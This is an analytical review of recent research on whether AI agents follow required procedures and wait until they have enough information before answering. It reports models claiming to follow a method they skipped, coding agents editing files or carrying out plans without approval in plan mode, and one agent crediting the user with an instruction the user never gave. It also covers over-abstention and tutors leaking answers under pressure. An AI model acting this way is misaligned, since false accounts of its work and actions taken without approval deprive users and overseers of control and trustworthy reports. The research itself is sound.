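When a model works through tools, the software that runs them can log every call. The log shows whether the model carried out the steps, whatever it wrote about them. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, compares the two records. In the main task, an agent has 50 files to check and can either open them one at a time or use a tool that processes them in a batch. Shin defines

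compliance gap = verbal compliance rate − actual compliance rate

The verbal rate is the share of sessions in which the model says it will follow or has followed the required method. The actual rate is the share of sessions in which it followed the method, according to the log.

Under the default wording, which Shin calls "None", six models processed the files in a batch in all 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 promised to read each file individually in all ten of its sessions and did so in none, a gap of 100 percentage points between what it promised and what it did.

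Compliance differed greatly between tasks:

| Required procedure | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| Read each file individually | 0% |
| Scan for personal data, mask it, then analyse | 4% |
| Read three sources individually, compare them, then give a verdict | 20% |
| Read a file, report on it, then go on to the next | 63% |
| Record the reason for each decision | 97% |

The scan–mask–analyse task is the closest to a staged instruction. It offers no batch tool as a shortcut, but the models still skipped the masking in 96% of sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, complying in 12% of its sessions. The requirement to read three sources before giving a verdict is also a kind of readiness gate. Claude Sonnet 4 always met it, while four of the other five models did so in at most 4% of sessions.

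Shin attributes the pattern to training, in which human raters reward detailed explanations but never see whether a model masked the data first. This is plausible, but no experiment measured what the training rewarded. Language models also readily record reasons, so the audit task may have been easier.

How to interpret the 0% result depends on what the models were told to do. Shin quotes the "None" wording as "check these files", which doesn't rule out a batch tool. If that was the whole instruction, the models defaulted to the batch tool without disobeying. But Claude's promises to read the files individually suggest that its prompt mentioned individual reading somewhere, because a model is unlikely to promise that unasked. When the prompt added "do NOT batch read", compliance rose to between 90% and 100% for four of the six models, but only to 10% for Llama 3.3 70B, and it stayed at zero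 for GPT-4o.

The same doubt applies to the correction experiment. A single corrective message during the session was enough to produce full compliance in all 30 sessions that used the default wording. The message may have reminded the models of an instruction they had ignored, or been the first clear instruction they received.

Removing the batch tool raised average compliance across three models from 0% to 74.7%. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini reached 100%, and Llama reached 24%. The removal works like a software gate because it takes away the easiest way to break the rule, so the result is weak evidence of whether the models would have followed the instruction with the tool still available. In a small pilot, Shin also fine-tuned two open-weight models on compliant sessions. They chose the right tool more often (67% of cases) but never completed the whole procedure.

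All six main models are now old. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B date from 2024, and the newest dates from 2025. Shin is also the sole author, so a replication on current models with the full prompts shown would be valuable. Shin describes the benchmark as the first to measure whether a model followed a user's procedure, but *MANTRA*, a 2026 benchmark of agents, credits at least two others, AgentOrca and SOP-Bench, with checking the steps an agent took.

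Shin also tested whether people could detect non-compliance from the text alone. Ten non-expert volunteers judged 29 sessions as genuine, partial or false compliance. Shin left one volunteer out of the main result because that person knew about the tool calls. Agreement among the other nine was slight (Fleiss' kappa of 0.130, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The majority recognised none of the 15 compliant sessions.

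Kappa measures whether raters agree, not how often they are right. Recognising 0 of the 15 compliant sessions is worse than guessing, since picking one of the three labels at random would get about five right. The raters evidently leaned towards suspicion. A rater who distrusted every session would also score 0 out of 15 while catching every violation, so the result is hard to interpret without the scores on the other 14 sessions. Language models given the same texts averaged between 40% and 53%, and the best scored 60%. Labelling every session compliant would have scored 52%.

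### Two theorems about the gap

Shin supports these results with two theorems. The first concerns training that rewards only text. Let R be the reward, which depends on the text y, and let U be the benefit to the user, which depends on the model's behaviour b. Suppose that the same text can accompany different behaviour. Then for any model π* that earns the highest reward, there is another model π† with

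R(π†) = R(π*) and U(π†) > U(π*)

Training could produce a model that is worse for the user but earns no less reward. Shin concludes that the expected compliance gap must be positive.

That conclusion doesn't follow. If the reward ignores behaviour, a model that always does what it says can earn the same maximum reward as one that doesn't, and its gap is zero. The proof gets a positive gap only in its last step, by assuming that behaviour drifts towards the easiest shortcut. That may well happen, but it is an empirical claim, and the 97% compliance with audit trails shows that the drift is not universal. The premise that the reward ignores behaviour may not hold for many current agents either, because developers also train them on whether they complete a task, for example whether their code passes its tests. Shin accepts that the theorem doesn't cover training that rewards the process.

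The second theorem is about detection. Let Y be the text, B the behaviour, and E[B | Y] the best prediction of the behaviour from the text. Shin defines the remainder as

D = B − E[B | Y]

and argues that for any judgement f(Y) based on the text alone,

I(D; f(Y)) = 0

Here, I is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity doesn't help predict the other. The proof relies on the data processing inequality, by which analyzing a message cannot add information about its source.

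D is by definition the part of the behaviour that the text fails to predict, so the theorem limits only that part and doesn't determine how large it is. Suppose that 90% of the agents that write "I opened each file" did so, and 90% of those that write "I checked the files" did not open each one. A reader could judge from the text whether an agent had opened each file and be right 90% of the time, but couldn't tell which agents were the exceptions.

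The proof also assumes that D is statistically independent of the text. If compliance is measured as yes or no and the text leaves any doubt about it, this can hold only when compliance is equally likely whatever the text says. The proof therefore assumes what it is supposed to establish, that the text is uninformative. Experiments such as the rater test are needed to measure how much a text reveals about an agent's behaviour. Shin's advice to check the log doesn't need either theorem, since a log is better evidence of a tool call than a promise to make one.

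### Missing calls and premature writes

*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of logged procedures, built from written manuals, most of them real. Its 285 tasks cover six areas, including airline bookings, retail and cabin safety. In the running example, which uses a manual on office hardware, staff must check the stock before sending someone to the warehouse, and must not order an item already in stock. The corresponding checks require one tool call, forbid another, and require the stock check to come before the warehouse assignment. A program applies these checks to the agent's log, so the grading itself needs no LLM judge.

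A language model wrote the checks and could have misread the manual. To catch such mistakes, Anand and colleagues had the model separately describe the procedure as a set of states and permitted actions. A solver (a program that finds cases satisfying a set of logical conditions) then searched for sequences of up to 16 calls that passed the checks but violated the description, or the reverse. The system repaired the conflicts it could and set aside the tasks it couldn't resolve. Of 703 generated tasks, 285 passed both this process and a human inspection.

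None of the six models tested complied at a very high rate. Their runs produced 10,895 failed checks, and 76% of these involved a missing call, either one that was required or one that an ordering rule refers to. For instance, an agent that never checks the stock fails the rule that the stock check must come first. Agents therefore omitted steps far more often than they did all the steps in the wrong order. However, a call with the wrong details also counts as missing, and one omission can fail several checks.

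Anand and colleagues also report premature writes, in which an agent changes something before looking anything up. This is the tool-using counterpart of a premature answer, and they describe it as typical of weaker models. Qwen3.6 never did it in the airline and retail tasks, where it was also the best model. They suggest that reading first may explain its lead, though this is only a correlation. By this definition, a single lookup is enough to avoid a premature write, even if it is unrelated to the change that follows.

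Checks on order can also miss an early action that the agent later repeats. In Anand and colleagues' example, the solver's version of the ordering rule requires only that some stock check come before some warehouse assignment. An agent that assigned a worker, checked the stock and then assigned the worker again would satisfy this rule. A test for premature answers has the same problem if it checks only that an answer follows the gate, and not whether one also came before it.

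### Tool order and reasoning order

A tool log shows which actions an agent requested and in what order. An agent can use the result of a stock check when assigning a worker only if the result comes back before it requests the assignment. Many models can request both actions in the same message, and the log then lists one call above the other even though the agent had not seen the stock result when it requested the assignment.

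The log doesn't show whether the agent used the result. It might have decided on the assignment before the check and run the check only because the manual required it. As with written stages, researchers can test this by changing the result and seeing whether the next action changes. Shin's planted errors partly test this, because an agent that correctly describes an error in one of the files must have received information from that file. The commuter prompt involves no tools, so the text is the only record. If the model looked up the fares with a tool, the log would show that the lookup came before the reply, but the model could have settled on day returns before the lookup.

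*When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues, 2026) examines a case in which the model can demonstrably answer the question beforehand. The study tested 11 models on chemistry questions that require several linked facts. In the staged version, a program runs the first search, and the model then chooses between searching again and giving a final answer, up to a limit of five searches. Before each new search, the model writes down what it has established so far.

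Working in stages improved the answers. GPT-4o answered 32% of the questions correctly from memory, 56% when it received all the necessary passages at once, 78% when it also reasoned step by step over them, and 82% with staged searches. Writing more doesn't fully explain the gain, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its thinking mode off, wrote less in the staged version than when it reasoned over the supplied passages, but scored 84% against 81%. Mistral Large solved 13.8% of the questions only with staged searches, but its total score was just 2.7 points higher than with the supplied passages, so staging must also have made it miss many questions it got right with those passages.

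Astaraki and colleagues measured compliance on the questions that each model could already answer from memory. Their procedural compliance rate is the share of these questions on which the model searched again after the compulsory first search, as its instructions to verify the answer required. They report that some newer models often bypassed the search loop, and that strict adherence remained difficult for frontier models.

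The rate counts searches, so it doesn't distinguish a real attempt at verification from a pointless second query. A model that stopped after one search may also have found the confirmation it needed in that search. The questions are still well chosen for studying premature answers, because a model that can already answer them gains the least by waiting.

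## Experiments that tell a model to wait until it knows enough

Astaraki and colleagues required models to keep searching on questions the models could already answer. A readiness gate matters more when the model can't know the answer yet. If the commuter asked "Should I buy the monthly pass?" and gave the fares only in later messages, any recommendation in the first reply would be a guess. Researchers create this situation by splitting a complete question into pieces and revealing them over several turns.

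### What models do when nobody tells them to wait

The approach comes from *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), in which Laban, Hayashi, Zhou and Neville split the instructions for tasks such as maths problems and database queries into pieces. A simulated user revealed one piece per turn. For comparison, the model also received all the pieces in a single message.

*Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reprints the scores of 13 models on four of the tasks. GPT-4.1 solved 89.7% of the maths problems from the single message and 70.7% in conversation. On database queries, its score fell from 86.5% to 46.0%. Averaged over the four tasks, the models kept between 56% and 70% of their single-message scores.

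Laban and colleagues blame early commitment. The model fills the gaps with assumptions, writes a complete answer, and then keeps using those assumptions even when later information contradicts them. The experiment had no readiness gate, so answering early broke no instruction, but a gate would have to overcome this tendency.

### An instruction to wait for medical evidence

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, added an instruction to wait. Their benchmark, MINT, splits 1,035 multiple-choice cases from five existing medical question sets into pieces by type of evidence. A short sample case first identifies the patient as a 66-year-old man, then adds one at a time that he is tired, has high blood pressure and drinks three beers a day, and ends with his temperature and pulse.

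In the main condition, the question and its options come first, and the evidence follows one piece at a time. At every turn, the model returns a short record with an action ("wait", "answer" or "change"), its current answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. The system prompt tells it to choose "wait" if there isn't enough information. The table gives results for nine of the 11 models on nine-turn cases, where turn 1 is the question alone.

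| Model | Average turn of first answer | Cases never answered | First answers correct | Correct with the whole case at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 7.2 | 46.7% | 77.3% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5 | 22.0% | 90.1% | 96.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.9 | 7.1% | 56.8% | 77.5% |
| o4-mini | 4.1 | 2.2% | 82.0% | 96.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 3.7 | 1.6% | 80.4% | 96.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.1 | 1.1% | 67.8% | 90.0% |
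| Med42-8B | 2.4 | 26.4% | 44.8% | 82.8% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 1.2 | 13.7% | 34.4% | 72.0% |
| Med42-70B | 1.0 | 0.0% | 40.7% | 90.7% |

The paper's headline finding is that models commit to over 55% of their answers within the first two turns. That figure appears to describe only GPT-5-mini, on cases re-divided into 4, 8, 12 or 16 turns. The table shows that timing varies widely between models. Med42-70B, a model fine-tuned for medicine, answered 99.9% of cases before seeing any evidence. GPT-5-mini did so in 5.9% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 3.7%.

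In a second condition, the evidence comes first and the question last. On the 600 cases from MedQA, the largest of the five sets, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 76.5% for first answers to 95.0%, almost the same as when it read the whole case at once. Med42-70B's accuracy rose from 38.5% to 79.0%. A model can't answer a question it hasn't seen, so this condition measures how much waiting improves accuracy, not whether the model follows an instruction to wait. Most users begin with the question, and Fang and colleagues describe the condition as an analytic control rather than a realistic way to deploy a model.

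Many models also recover accuracy if they are allowed to revise their answers. GPT-5-mini's final answers on MedQA were 94.8% correct even when the question came first. It changed a wrong answer to a right one in 20.0% of cases and did the reverse in 1.7%. Med42-70B recovered only to 68.3%, and the small Qwen2.5-3B got worse with more evidence, falling from 36.2% to 29.8%. The strong models recovered where Laban and colleagues found losses, probably because the task formats differ. Revising a multiple-choice answer means changing one letter, whereas a model that has written a program on a false assumption must find and undo every consequence. In both formats, final accuracy doesn't show whether the model answered before it had enough information, which matters because a patient may act on the first answer.

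Some models have the opposite problem and sometimes never answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 left 21.7% of the MedQA cases unanswered even after seeing all the evidence. Its final accuracy of 93.2% covers only the cases it answered, so it got about 73% of all the cases right, compared with about 90% when the question came last. The system prompt doesn't say how many turns to expect, so Claude may have been waiting for more evidence. These omissions also weaken the paper's conclusion that models that wait longer lose less accuracy. The two models that waited longest skipped 47% and 22% of their cases, and the skipped cases were presumably harder than average.

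### The pull of laboratory results

Fang and colleagues also varied when the laboratory results appeared in ten-turn cases. When the results came at turn 2, straight after the question, GPT-5-mini gave its first answer at that turn in 75.0% of cases. The share was 88.0% for diseases that doctors diagnose largely from laboratory tests and 45.5% for others. When the results came later, the model gave its first answer at the same turn in 13.9% of cases for turn 5 and 8.3% for turn 10.

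The two later figures exaggerate the contrast because the model has already answered most cases by turn 10, so few first answers remain. A fairer comparison would count only the cases still unanswered when the results arrive. The sample was also probably small, since all these percentages fit a set of 36 cases, 25 of the first kind and 11 of the second. Even so, the 75% figure at turn 2 shows the model giving its first answer much earlier than it usually does.

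The laboratory results affected when the model answered more than they affected whether it was right. Across the 249 MedQA cases that include them, GPT-5-mini's first answers were about 77% correct wherever the results came. According to the abstract, keeping salient evidence for later prevents a drop in accuracy of up to 23.3%. That number instead matches the difference in accuracy between Claude's first answers when the question came first and its answers when the question came last, with the laboratory results late in both.

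### Bad judgement and disobedience

A model that answers at turn 3 of 9 may have ignored the instruction to wait, or it may have followed the instruction and wrongly concluded that it had enough information. The output is the same in both cases. Early answers can also be well judged. Fang and colleagues report that 18.5% of the answers GPT-5-mini gave in the first two turns were wrong, so most were right.

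The ambiguity arises because MINT has a self-judged gate, in which the model decides whether the condition holds. With an externally checkable gate, someone else can verify from the record whether the condition was met, as in "do not recommend a ticket until the user has said how many other trips they make". With a self-judged gate, only extreme cases are clear violations, such as answering a question that asks for the most likely diagnosis and lists four or five options but doesn't describe a patient. By that standard, GPT-5-mini clearly disobeyed in 5.9% of cases, and most of its 55% is a matter of judgement.

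The Ready stage in the commuter prompt also relies on the model to judge whether it knows enough. Listing the required facts in the prompt would let a tester check whether the model had them before answering, but whoever writes the prompt would have to know in advance which facts matter. A tester who keeps the model's own judgment could at least use a confidence score like the one in MINT, because a model that answers with a stated confidence of 0.3 is very unlikely to have judged that it knew enough.

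### Problems where sufficiency is a fact

Real medical questions also make poor tests of sufficiency because a model can often answer them correctly with too little information. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model only the opening information from a set of medical cases, and it still chose the right option 58% to 69% of the time. They therefore built MT-INFOSEEK, a benchmark in which a program can check whether the model had enough information when it answered.

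Each structured problem consists of variables linked by rules, with some values missing. Let Ω be the set of all situations that fit the rules and everything the model has learned so far, and let Y(ω) be the answer in situation ω. The model has enough information when

Y(ω₁) = Y(ω₂) for every ω₁ and ω₂ in Ω

The difficulty of a problem is k, the smallest number of further facts that would guarantee a single answer, whatever those facts turned out to be. Suppose a mystery animal can swim and must be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Three facts are needed to guarantee an answer, so k is 3. They are whether the animal has gills, which identifies the shark, whether it has feathers, which identifies the penguin, and whether it lays eggs, which distinguishes the turtle from the dolphin.

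In the logic problems, the model gets rules about a person called Alice and has to determine whether she has some attribute, asking about one other attribute per turn. The prompt tells the model that the initial facts are insufficient and that it must ask before it answers, so an immediate answer clearly breaches the instruction. If the model stops after learning only one of three necessary facts, it has misjudged whether it knows enough, and the program can detect that too. Every problem comes in a true and a false version, so a model that always guesses scores about 50%.

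| Model | Enough information, k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Correct answers, k = 3 | Asked more than needed, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 97.5% | 95.5% | 97.3% | 81.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 97.8% | 94.0% | 90.3% | 95.3% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 98.3% | 90.8% | 85.8% | 93.5% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.5% | 60.3% | 40.5% | 67.5% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.3% | 61.0% | 38.0% | 69.8% | 29.0% |
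| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 71.0% | 49.0% | 27.5% | 61.8% | 23.3% |

Accuracy makes the weaker performers look better than they are. Gemini 3 Flash had enough information in 40.5% of the hardest runs. If it answered those correctly and guessed in the rest with a 50% chance of being right, it would score about 70%, close to its actual 67.5%. The models that rarely stopped too soon usually kept asking questions after they had enough information, which in a product would mean unnecessary questions for the user.

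How often a model gathers enough information before answering seems to depend on the task. On problems about gene networks, where four facts were missing and the model had to identify the network's final state, Gemini 3.1 Pro gathered enough information in 90.6% of runs and GPT-5 in 62.8%. On logic problems, GPT-5 had the higher rate. Gemini 3.1 Pro ran under fewer conditions than the other models. All the models tested are older than the strongest ones of late 2026, so the rates are probably out of date.

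On a related gene task with three facts missing, Qwen3-Next-80B asked an average of 0.545 questions per run, so it must have asked none in at least 45% of runs. The model was told that the observations were insufficient, but it was also told to ask "when uncertain", so an overconfident model could ask nothing and still comply with that instruction.

Most early stopping seems to come from misjudging how much information is missing. When Huang and colleagues asked models how many facts were missing from a logic problem, the models answered "none" only 0.6% of the time, but their answers were usually too low. When two facts were missing, they underestimated about four times as often as they overestimated. GPT-5 gave the right number for 93.5% of problems with one missing fact, 50.0% with two and 25.5% with three. A model with this bias could follow an instruction to wait and still answer too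 soon, because it would underestimate how much was missing.

The reminder that the facts are insufficient helped only some models. Without it, the share of runs with enough information fell by 14.1 percentage points for Qwen3-4B on the logic task and by 13.7 for Qwen3-30B on the gene task. GPT-5-mini showed no measurable change on either task.

Two other results are relevant to the Missing stage of the commuter prompt, which asks for all the unknowns at once. When models could name up to four facts in advance, none picked exactly the right set for more than 40% of the logic problems at k = 2, or more than 20% at k = 3. With the same total number of questions, models often did better when they could spread them over several turns and react to each reply. The Ready stage checks only the facts the model has listed, so it doesn't detect any that the model overlooked in the Missing stage. Letting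 the model add to the list after each of the commuter's replies might help it find more of them.

The order of questions can also matter. In a part of the benchmark built from clinical guidelines, an early finding determines which test is relevant next. Models that asked questions in the guideline's order reached the correct recommendation more often, even among runs that had collected every necessary fact. This correlation doesn't show that the order caused the better results, because a model that understands the case better will probably both ask in a sensible order and reach the right conclusion.

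### Rejecting early answers

Huang and colleagues also tested a simple program that enforced a minimum number of questions. On logic problems with three missing facts, the program rejected any answer that came before the third question and told the model to ask another. After three questions, the model could answer at any point, even if it hadn't asked the right ones.

Across 400 runs per model, the share that ended with enough information rose from 27.5% to 53.2% for Qwen3-30B and from 56.0% to 65.7% for Qwen3-4B. For gpt-oss-20b and GPT-5-mini, which were already above 80%, the gains of 0.7 and 2.9 points could be due to chance. The Qwen models also asked more questions than the rule required, perhaps because a rejection was evidence that they had been too confident.

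Huang and colleagues interpret this result cautiously because the rule reveals how many facts are missing, which no real user would know, and forces the model to continue. They take the gains as a sign that correction can bring out an ability, not as evidence that the models can judge for themselves when they know enough. With the gate, Qwen3-30B still lacked necessary information in 46.8% of runs because the program counted questions without checking whether they were the right ones.

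### A dispute about the cause

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, reject the view that early answers are simply a defect. Developers train models to be helpful, and a typical user would rather have a provisional answer than a series of questions. On this account, the trouble starts afterwards. The user adds a fragment that is meant as a correction, and the model takes it as approval of what it has assumed. They split the probability of a reply into two parts:

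P(reply | conversation) = Σ P(reply | intent) × P(intent | conversation), summed over the possible intents

The first factor is the ability to carry out a clear request, and the second is the ability to work out what the user wants. Liu and colleagues argue that only the second gets worse in conversation, and that larger models won't fix the problem because they only get better at guessing what an average user would mean.

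To test this, they added a second model, a "mediator", which rewrites the conversation as one complete request. The main model sees only the rewritten version. On four of Laban and colleagues' tasks, GPT-5.2 averaged about 91% when it got the full instructions at once, 48.5% when they came in pieces, and 72.6% when they came in pieces and the mediator combined them. For DeepSeek-V3.2 in its thinking mode, the figures were 94.7%, 60.8% and 81.9%. Forgetting doesn't seem to be the main problem, since a memory system that retrieved earlier facts raised GPT-4o mini's score only from 53.6% to 56.5%, while the mediator raised it to 73.9%.

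The mediator's success fits both explanations. In the paper's example, one of its rules is to ignore the assistant's earlier responses, so it also removes the premature answers that Laban and colleagues blame. In their single-message condition, models do well on the same fragments when none of their own replies come in between, which is evidence against fragmentary wording as the main obstacle. A useful experiment would delete the model's early replies and leave the user's messages unchanged.

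The argument about model size is also weaker than it looks. Liu and colleagues say that performance falls by a nearly constant 60% across models, but in the scores that Li, Chen and colleagues reprint, models keep roughly 60% of their performance. That share also varies widely between models on the same task and between tasks for the same model. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, kept 98% of its score on code and 40% on database queries.

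The two accounts have much the same implication for a prompt writer. If the model waits to answer, it has no wrong draft to stick to, and the user's next message can't look like approval of one.

### Rewarding a model for abstaining

Li, Chen and colleagues tried to train models out of answering too early. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards only correct answers, so a model gains nothing by abstaining when it lacks information. The researchers simulated whole conversations and gave a reward of 1 for a correct final answer when the user had revealed every piece of the problem, or for abstaining when the conversation stopped with pieces missing. Everything else earned 0. Training began with complete problems, moved to problems split into two pieces, and added another piece each time the model's rewards were high enough, up to five.

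This training rewards both halves of a readiness gate, whereas Guo and colleagues' maths-tutor test covered only withholding. After the training, Qwen3-8B kept 75.1% of its single-message performance in conversation, up from 62.6%. GPT-4o judged that it abstained in 73.4% of conversations with missing pieces, up from 33.5%. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, without this training, abstained in about a third of such conversations. The training data contained only maths and code, yet Qwen3-8B's score on database queries in conversation rose from 46.1% to 63.2%.

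The two rewards are hard to balance. The table shows how results for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B changed as the share of training conversations with missing pieces increased.

| Conversations with missing pieces | Single-message performance kept | Abstained when pieces were missing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.8% | 23.0% |
| 0% | 64.3% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 62.6% | 72.8% |
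| 50% | 27.4% | 92.8% |

With no reward for abstaining, the model waited even less often than before. At 10%, it improved on both measures. At 50%, abstaining became the easier way to earn a reward, and the model often abstained even when the user had told it everything it needed.

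## Deployed products and published prompts that hold back an answer

Li, Chen and colleagues trained a model to withhold an answer when it lacked information. Product developers often start with instructions instead, and some add software to enforce them. Tutoring products withhold the answer to an exercise so that the student works it out, and coding agents in a planning mode withhold edits until the user approves a plan. The evidence from use is uneven because companies tend to publish favourable averages and users the worst failures.

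### Study mode and its rivals

OpenAI launched study mode for ChatGPT in July 2025 to lead students through a problem with questions and hints. *Introducing study mode* (OpenAI, 2025) attributes the behaviour to "custom system instructions", so at launch it depended on a system prompt. OpenAI chose this approach because it let the company learn quickly from feedback, and accepted that it would cause "some inconsistent behavior and mistakes across conversations". It planned to train the behaviour into its main models later.

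In a short blog post, *OpenAI*, Willison (2025) published part of what appears to be the prompt, after several different requests to ChatGPT had returned the same text. The prompt forbids the model, in capitals, to do the user's work. It also tells the model to ask about the user's goals or school year before starting, but to carry on at a tenth-grade level if the user doesn't say. This is a very soft readiness gate, because the model may continue without the information.

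OpenAI's help page *Using study mode in ChatGPT* still warned in late October 2026 that the mode may sometimes give a direct answer. OpenAI gives no failure rate. Students can also switch the mode off, unless a parent or school administrator has required it. *TeachLM* (2025), a paper on training models to tutor, describes dozens of hand-run conversations with study mode and its equivalents from Anthropic and Google, and lists giving away answers among the modes' faults. The researchers call this assessment informal. They couldn't run a large, repeatable test because developers don't offer these modes through an API.

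Google has published counts from a trial of Gemini's Guided Learning with 1,763 secondary pupils (Ghahramani, 2026, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*). Across more than 113,000 interactions, Gemini asked a guiding question in 76% of its messages and gave a direct solution in 2% of cases. This is weak evidence about prompts, because Google also tuned the system to behave this way and the pupils rarely pushed for answers. Questions that sought a solution fell from 25% of the total in the first week to 10% in the last. If Gemini gave direct solutions only in response to those questions, it answered very roughly one in ten of them with a solution.

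### Tutors under pressure

A tutor that gives in and supplies the answer can harm the student. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) cites a randomised trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand secondary pupils. Those who practised with an ordinary chatbot did better during practice but worse on a later exam without it. Those whose chatbot guided them instead of answering also did better during practice, and they did not do worse on the exam.

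*Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (Zhao, Knežević and Käser, 2026) measures how well tutors withhold an answer from a student determined to get it. Each tutor received the solutions to 240 maths word problems and instructions to guide the student without revealing them. Another model, fine-tuned to extract answers, played the student. The table shows the share of conversations in which the tutor revealed the answer.

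| Tutor model | Instruction only | With a "reason" field | With a second model checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 3% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82% | 38% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 70% | 3% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 80% | 8% | 8% |
| GPT-5 | 4.6% | Not tested | Not tested |

GPT-5 did far better than the others, although one of its replies to a student gave a range for the answer, between 9 and 11. Zhao and colleagues did not count this as a leak.

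The "reason" field is a short stage in which the tutor plans how to guide the student before replying. The large reductions are good evidence that a written stage can help a model hold back an answer, though the field may work partly by reminding the tutor of the rule.

The leak rates also depend heavily on the simulated student. When an ordinary prompted model played the student, Qwen2.5 32B as the tutor leaked the answer in 4% of conversations instead of 70%. The student solved the problem itself in 75% of those conversations, which left the tutor little to reveal. Testing with a cooperative student can therefore make a tutor look much less likely to leak answers than it is.

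The rate of premature disclosure also depends on whether it is counted per turn or per conversation. *SocraticRepair* (2026) compares GPT-4o with a tutor trained to give help in small steps, in 159 debugging conversations each. GPT-4o disclosed the solution prematurely in 7.4% of its turns and 33.3% of its conversations. These figures are consistent, since a 7.4% risk on each of five turns gives about a 32% chance of at least one disclosure. The trained tutor disclosed the solution prematurely in 1.9% of turns and 12.6% of conversations, even though its conversations were longer.

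Some tutors are designed to give the answer eventually. *Generative AI alone may not be enough* (2025) describes a tutor for mathematical proofs whose developers instructed it to ask guiding questions but deliberately let students who kept asking have the proof. A tester would have to know this before counting a reply that gives the proof as a failure.

### Coding agents that must plan before they edit

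A coding agent's planning mode is easier to enforce than a tutor's instruction to withhold an answer, because the agent needs a tool to change a file and software can block that tool. Developers' documentation shows that many of them rely on such blocks. Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin (2026), in *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI*, explain that Google's agent gets only a subset of its tools while it plans. xAI's coding agent may edit only the plan file until the user approves the plan, and the software rejects other edits.

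According to its *Plan Mode* documentation, the small open-source agent Rune both adds stronger planning instructions to the prompt and restricts the model's tools. It hides the tools for writing and editing files and running commands, and denies any call to them.

Each product's maker decides which tools count as read-only. According to *What is Plan mode?*, Continue's plan mode permits all tools that connect through MCP, a common standard for linking models to outside services, and some of those could presumably change things. Rune denies MCP tools unless the user has marked them as safe. Claude Code's plan mode lets read-only tools run, but sends some other calls to the developer's own approval code or, where an automatic mode is available, to a classifier, which can make mistakes. A developer who wants a firmer barrier can add a deny rule, which blocks a tool in every mode.

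Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has had repeated breaches of its plan mode. Carlos reported one with Claude 4.6 Opus in March 2026, in *Cursor edited a file while in plan mode*, and Cursor's staff called it a known issue. In *Plan mode allows editing files still*, staff described a bug that varied by model and recommended switching away from Gemini 3 Pro. When art_m complained in *Another PLAN-mode disaster*, staff replied that a model can get the mode wrong because of what is in its context. In *AI implementing plans without acceptance*, the agent carried out a plan without approval and attributed to the user an instruction the user had not written.

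These replies suggest that Cursor enforced the mode at least partly by prompt. If the software had blocked every editing tool, a confused model could not have changed a file. The threads don't show how common the problem was, since users with no complaint rarely post. Cursor may have fixed the problem since.

A planning mode ends with a person's approval, and people seem to take that step seriously. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users reject 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action. Many of those single requests are routine, but Anthropic also suspects that users often approve them by reflex.

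### A rule in plain view

A model can also break a standing instruction in the same message that accurately restates it. In an article for the technology publisher O'Reilly, a programmer describes managing a software project with Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent. The programmer had told it that every outstanding fix must go into the current release, but it kept proposing to move some fixes to a later release. In one message it accurately restated the rule against deferrals and still listed several items as acceptable to defer.

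The agent itself searched about six weeks of chat history and found more than a dozen such incidents. Nobody counted how often it obeyed the rule, so the incidents don't yield a failure rate. In five of them the rule was present in the conversation, so forgetting can't be the whole explanation. A separate agent with its own memory also offered deferral as an option while noting that the rule excluded it.

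The programmer came to think the deferrals were part of a wider habit of ending each reply by proposing more work. Banning phrases such as "want me to" didn't solve the problem, because the agent could make the same proposal in other words. A later rule instead described the desired end state, telling the agent to finish once a unit of work is complete and leave nothing pending. Over hundreds of turns after that, replies no longer ended with such proposals. But this was an uncontrolled trial by one user, though a second reported a similar experience, and the programmer admits they may have steered around the problem. In parallel work, the pressure to continue reappeared in places the rule didn't cover.

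The commuter prompt already describes an acceptable end state of this kind. It forbids an early answer and also tells the model to ask for the missing fact "and stop here".

Programmers who write instructions for agents also distinguish between a rule and a gate. "Verify claims before asserting them" is a rule, and an agent that is confident in a claim can skip the check. The gate version requires the agent to search the web, then give the addresses of the pages it found, and only then make the claim. This replaces "Did I verify this?", which is easy to answer with a yes, with "Do I have the addresses?", which has a definite answer. The distinction resembles the one between externally checkable and self-judged gates in the medical experiments.

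The commuter's Ready stage could be made more like a gate by requiring the model to quote the user's statement about other trips before answering. A tester could then check the quotation. The model can still ignore either version, since both are only text in a prompt. The claim that gates work much better is based on practitioners' experience, not on counts. It would be simple to test by writing the same condition into a prompt in each form and comparing the results.

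### Two published protocols

Some people publish more ambitious prompts as general methods for making a model stop and think. One such protocol starts with a pause called R0, in which the model is supposed to discard its first impulse and wait for the second. It then has several states of deeper reflection and four checks on any proposed action, including one for side effects and one for changes that nobody requested. Its author claims that it acts before the first token, whereas other techniques act only after the model has committed itself.

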